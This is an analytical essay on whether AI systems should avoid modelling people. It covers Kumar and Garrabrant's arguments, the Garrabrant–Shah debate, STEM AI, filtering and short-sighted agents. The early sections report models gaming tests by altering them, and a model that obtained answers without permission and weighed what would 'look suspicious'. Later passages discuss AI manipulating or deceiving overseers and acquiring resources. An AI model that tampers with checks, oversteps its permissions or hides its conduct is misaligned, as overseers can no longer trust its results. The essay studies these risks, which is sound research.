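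Two models from Redwood Research provide further evidence that the training target matters. Their training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to cheat by changing the tests. In one set of short coding tasks, this kind of training raised the average preference for the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The grader in these experiments was a program, so a model needs no information about human judgement to score well. Avoiding human models would therefore not be enough to prevent this failure. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument applies to any judge that a system can learn to satisfy, whether a person or a program. If developers train and check a model with the same grader, a good score is weak evidence that the model does what they want.

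### Signs in models from 2026

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence about newer models from documents published between April and June 2026. Anthropic looked for signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. It found them in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The research organisation METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

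The evidence for Claude Fable 5 is more detailed. Linear probes showed that its internal activity distinguished training tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder. This distinction grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Researchers could therefore both read the information and show that the model used it, which most studies of implicit human models have not done. However, the information was about a grader, which need not be a person.

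Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. When deciding what to submit, it considered what "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This model does seem to have used an expectation about human reviewers. But the evidence comes from its written reasoning, and Højmark and colleagues warn that such reasoning often doesn't neatly match what a model finally does.

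## Whether to build systems that know little about people

A system with no information about people could not aim for their approval, so their approval would be better evidence that its work was good. Kumar and Garrabrant's four other reasons for wanting such systems concern programming errors, threats, simulated minds and agents that nobody planned.

### Programming errors

Engineers may build something slightly different from what they designed, because of a bug or confusion about the design. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want every system close to the intended one to be safe. If a bug makes a system meant for one small job pursue some objective without limit, they would prefer that objective to be abstract, such as solving puzzles. A sign error that reverses a puzzle-solver's score makes it fail at puzzles, but the same error in a system scored on how well people's lives are going makes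 it pursue the outcomes people would hate most.

The accident with GPT-2 was a small case of this. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains why the model wrote fluent obscenity, when a reversed reward would usually produce gibberish. The intended score was roughly r − βD, where r is the predicted human rating and D measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing. Reversing the whole score gives −r + βD, which rewards the model for abandoning ordinary language. But the bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, so the two reversals presumably cancelled out for the penalty:

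−(r + βD) = −r − βD.

The model therefore looked for the lowest ratings while still writing natural English. OpenAI describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

Ordinary engineering can catch many such errors. OpenAI suggests letting anyone who rates outputs stop the training, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to halt the assembly line. Any rater who saw this model's output would have stopped it. The safeguard is weaker if the system can do harm before anyone checks its output.

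Keeping a system ignorant of people also doesn't prevent errors unrelated to human values. A system that solved puzzles without limit might take over the electricity supply to run more computers, without needing to know what the electricity had been for. *Thoughts on Human Models* makes the narrower claim that, whatever the chance of a catastrophe, the very worst outcomes depend on information about what people value. That seems right, but its importance depends on how likely an error leading to those outcomes is in a system with ordinary safeguards.

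### Threats

If an AI system cares about people, someone can coerce it by threatening to harm them. For example, if a system managed a hospital's budget and valued the patients' lives, a criminal could threaten to disable the ventilators unless it paid. The same threat would not work on a system that valued only proofs of theorems. Kumar and Garrabrant treat this as a security problem because it arises even when the system has exactly the right values.

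One reply is that the system should refuse to pay. Suppose a successful threat earns the criminal 10, and carrying out a failed one costs them 2. If the system gives in with probability q, threatening it is profitable when

10q > 2(1 − q),

which means when q is above one sixth. Nobody gains by threatening a system that they know will never give in. But the criminal has to know this and believe it, and patients may die if the criminal doesn't.

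Even if the machine were built without human values, the criminal could still threaten the hospital's managers, who also value their patients' lives. The machine adds to the risk mainly if it is easier to fool than the managers or quicker to pay.

### Simulated minds and unplanned agents

A sufficiently detailed model of a person might share whatever makes people matter morally, such as the capacity to feel pain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such computations "mind crime". If a system planned how to break bad news by simulating a thousand patients in full detail, each simulated patient might feel real distress.

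Existing human models vary widely in detail. A list of five weights for a driver's preferences, or a record of how fast a cook works, could not plausibly suffer. The argument is stronger for systems that simulate whole people, but designers could avoid this by keeping their models coarse. Even removing human models might not be enough, because an agent that learns from rewards and penalties in a simulated world might matter morally without resembling a person. Researchers have no agreed test for which computations matter morally.

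The remaining argument is that predicting people may require planning. A good way to predict a strong chess player's next move is to search for good moves, and a program that does this can play chess itself. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a system built to predict people could similarly end up with parts that pursue goals of their own. They think modelling people makes this only slightly more likely.

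Even that small increase is uncertain. Go programs that have never seen a human game also search for winning moves, so planning arises without human models. And if training makes a program imitate people, it copies human goals, which are probably less dangerous than goals that arose by accident.

### The conversation of 2021

By February 2021, when he discussed human models with Shah, Garrabrant had a reason for avoiding them that he thought stronger than any of these: it would give overseers a simpler rule to enforce. If a system is supposed to design batteries, they can stop it whenever its internal activity shows that it is modelling people. They can't use this rule on a tutoring program, which has to model people, so they would have the harder job of telling helpful modelling from manipulation.

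He considered it plausible that a very capable system would be much easier to align if it worked on physics. He gave a smaller but non-negligible probability to such systems doing enough to get the world safely through the arrival of advanced AI. He complained that nearly all research focused instead on approaches centred on people, such as assistance games and iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed. In amplification, people split a hard question into easier ones with the help of AI systems, and a new system learns to produce the combined answer directly.

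Shah thought the task mattered more than the source of the feedback, so he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he saw no need to give up amplification, since a system trained this way only on physics questions might not know much about people.

Garrabrant replied that the people in amplification also supervise how the system reaches its answers. Suppose two systems learn to design bridges. The first is scored on whether its bridge stands up in a simulation, which depends on physics. Engineers also grade the second on each step of its reasoning. Their grades depend partly on which arguments they find clear and which mistakes they tend to miss, so the system can learn about both. Shah came to accept this point and said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim.

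This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to avoid human models. Without feedback on its reasoning, a system may reach good results by methods that nobody understands, and Shah thought it would be "really rough" to do without that feedback. Garrabrant hoped that people could supervise by following procedures so strict that well-meaning aliens could follow them equally well. The system would then learn the procedure and very little about the people. He wasn't sure this was possible, and any judgement the procedure left to the supervisors would give the system information about them.

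Garrabrant therefore saw two risks. A system that doesn't learn from people how to reason has to find out by trial and error, somewhat as evolution did, and the result may be alien. If the system does learn from people, it may become impossible to check for manipulation. He didn't claim to know which risk was greater, and he wanted researchers to study both because he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan.

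Shah was fairly satisfied with his own plan, amplification with human oversight. He thought it was more than a hundred times as likely to work as building systems that know little about people, and he wouldn't have put resources into such systems. He also expected their safety advantage to disappear as they improved. A science system slightly more capable than people would struggle to deceive overseers it knew nothing about. But if a vastly more capable one had goals, it would have a reason to acquire resources, and therefore to learn about the world and the people in it, which it might do very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever.

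A member of the audience asked whether reasoning about agents in general should count as modelling humans, since a system could attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents less frightening than reasoning about people, but still frightening, and he feared that no very powerful system could do without it. Shah said that anyone building systems that avoid modelling humans should probably forbid reasoning about agents too. That would make the rule much harder to follow, since a program that plans its own research has to reason about at least one agent, itself.

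Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether to model people, and then either do it very well or not at all. The case for deciding early is that a system with a partial model of people could be worse than one with a very good model or none. It might know enough to find what reviewers overlook but too little to work out what they want. Shah prefers to talk about degrees of modelling. If every useful system learns something about people, as Shah expects, designers have to decide how much it should learn and for which tasks.

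### Systems confined to science and engineering

The most direct way to follow Garrabrant's rule is STEM AI, a proposal to train a system only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use tools that read the system's internal activity to check that it wasn't modelling anything else.

The check would need to be better than existing probes, which can miss information if researchers look for it in the wrong form. It would also have to cover anything the system built. A system that was limited to engineering might design a second program that studied people, and the rule would not automatically apply to that program.

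A system that did only science could still be very valuable if it got good results. But it would be of little use for alignment research, because much of that research is about people. It could therefore speed up the technology for building dangerous AI without helping to make AI safe. Garrabrant suggested having the system develop brain-scanning technology, so that simulated people could do the alignment research. He called one version of this plan silly, and Shah would have bet against finding a workable version, though not at 99% confidence.

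Narrow systems that know little about people already exist. Both men accepted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does useful science without modelling people. The Go program AlphaGo began by studying games between people, while its successor AlphaZero taught itself, as MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounts, so the human games were a useful shortcut but not necessary.

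Reasoning across many kinds of problem is harder to get without human data. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples it sees, and anyone can read its reasoning. On the public test set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of reasoning puzzles, it solved 13.33% of the tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. A second version rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

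AlexNot is close to the sort of system Garrabrant's rule requires, since overseers could read a solution and see whether it referred to people. But it is much weaker than systems that learn from human data. Combining it with a neural-network solver raised its score to 31.53% on a contest leaderboard that used different tasks. Its design also includes some information about people, because its search uses built-in patterns inspired by research on human cognition.

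### What AI mathematics shows

Mathematics looks like the best subject for a general system without human models because, as in Go, a program can check the result. The transit designers had no such independent check. If a proof is written in a suitable formal language, software can confirm each step and reject a false argument, however elegant it is.

AI systems now prove major theorems. Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, reports that OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026 with AI-created solutions to problems across mathematics. In 2021, Shah said he would probably bet against training a system to do good scientific reasoning in general without human models, because learning to reason from people seemed much easier. Progress in mathematical AI supports his view, because it has come largely from language models trained on human text, which includes novels, arguments and gossip as well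 as textbooks and proofs.

The results therefore don't settle whether a system without human models could do the same work. Human text may have taught these models a general way of reasoning that they could have learned from another source, or things specific to human mathematics, such as which lemmas tend to be useful. A proper test would train a system only on formal mathematics and measure how much worse it performed. The Go programs give some reason for hope, but the rules of Go supply a complete goal. The rules of logic allow endless true statements, and mathematicians care about very few of them. Someone would still have to choose the problems, and every choice would give the system some information about what people find interesting.

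*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* is the nearest thing to such a test of general learning. Levine (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, starts with two untrained models:

1. The generator writes a program for a very simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation.
2. The computer runs the program, which prints a string of bytes.
3. The learner tries to predict each byte from those before it.
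4. The generator earns reward for strings at the edge of what the learner can predict, so the problems become harder as the learner improves.

A program that prints zeros soon becomes too easy for the learner, and one whose output looks random is too hard. Neither model trains on natural data, but the learner's predictions on several natural datasets improved steadily with more computing power. The learner also learned to pick up new patterns from its input without further training.

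This is a proof of concept, and predicting data somewhat better is far from proving theorems. It does support Garrabrant's hope that some general ability can come from sources other than people. It also makes Shah's worry more concrete, because a system that quickly picks up patterns in any input may begin to learn about its users during its first conversation with them, even if it learned little about people in training.

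### Growing up in a simulated world

A simulated world would give a system richer experience than strings of bytes, still without human text. Some investors are now funding this kind of research, for reasons that have little to do with avoiding human models. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, founded the London company Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round in Europe. Silver wants its systems to learn without human data, which he compares to a fossil fuel. In *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, FutureSearch's median forecast for the company's first public result is late 2027, and it expects the result to come from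 games or simulated environments. The company therefore provides no evidence yet about the method's limits.

In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver argues that simulation will help with safety because developers will be able to see how an agent behaves towards others, including less intelligent ones. That would be useful, but the agent would have to live among other agents, which gives it a reason to model them. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained across many kitchens predicted people's movements better than chance, even though it had never encountered a person. A simulated society might therefore produce a system that has no facts about people in particular but has a good grasp of how to influence whoever it encounters. The society would also contain many of the simulated beings whose moral status is in doubt.

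Leaving the simulation would cause further problems. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they believe the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, an agent that leaves its simulation for an office or a hospital must keep learning there, and much of what it has to learn will be about people.

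### Filtering text and hiding facts

Developers who want to keep the advantages of human text could try to remove the parts that reveal most about people. A filter would score each document and discard those above some threshold. But if a billion documents contain useful information about human behaviour, a filter that catches 99.9% of them still leaves a million. A stricter filter would also remove much of the text developers want to keep, since even a physics textbook reflects what its author expected students to find confusing.

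Filtering has worked better on narrow subjects. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text after removing material relevant to biological weapons. The models lacked much of that knowledge and performed normally on unrelated tasks, but they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Human psychology is far broader than biological weapons, and users supply information about it in almost every message.

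Christiano considered a more limited aim in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Suppose engineers train a system to answer questions such as whether a bridge is safe. It could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to predict what the engineers would say. Both earn the same reward in training as long as the engineers are right. If the system already has a good human model, it can reuse that model, so prediction may be easier to learn than honest reporting. Hiding information about people from the system would remove that advantage.

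Christiano doubted that this would work, because the system's surroundings leak information about people. The folders on a computer, for example, show how its owner divides up the world. He thought a moderate leak might be harmless but would make him quite uncomfortable. Training also reveals a lot, because the system needs to see human answers to learn how to answer. From those answers, it could work out how people picture the world and then describe that picture instead of the truth.

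More broadly, he objected to any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting more capable. He preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people and its own training very well, though he could imagine returning to the idea if everything else failed.

Engineers could try to use training to keep a system ignorant about people. Garrabrant mentioned a technique for making credit scores ignore race. A second program tries to predict each applicant's race from the scoring system's internal activity, and engineers train the scoring system until the second program fails. He wanted a similar but much better technique for keeping a system from thinking about people.

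The technique is hard to apply to general facts about people, because they don't vary from case to case as race varies between applicants. The second program can't tell an applicant's race unless the information is in the scoring system, so its failure is evidence that the information isn't there. But it could learn for itself that people dislike being lied to, and would then give the right answer whatever the main system contained. If its training or computing power were limited to keep it ignorant, the main system might still hold the information in a form too complicated for the weaker program to find.

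### Agents that care only about what happens next

Another approach would let a system know about people but remove its reason to manipulate them over time, by making it short-sighted, so that it chooses each action only for its immediate result. Suppose an agent could spend ten steps gaining an operator's trust, losing one point on each, and then use that trust to gain 100 points. An agent that plans ahead would do this for a net gain of 90 points, but a short-sighted agent would never take the first step, because it only loses a point. A looser version would let the agent consider results up to the end of the current task, but none after it.

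A short-sighted system can still contain information about people. The theorem about such agents shows only that their choices need not reveal exact predictions. A short-sighted system can also manipulate people when doing so brings an immediate reward. In human feedback training, raters often judge one reply at a time, and flattery can earn a high rating immediately. Scoring only immediate results also doesn't guarantee that the trained system will pursue only those results, so developers would have to inspect its internal activity with the same imperfect tools as before.

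The restriction also rules out much useful work. A city's transport system, for example, takes years to build, and every early step costs money and provides no journeys. Designers could score each step by how good people expect its eventual results to be, but the agent would then be learning from people's approval again and could score higher by modelling that approval.
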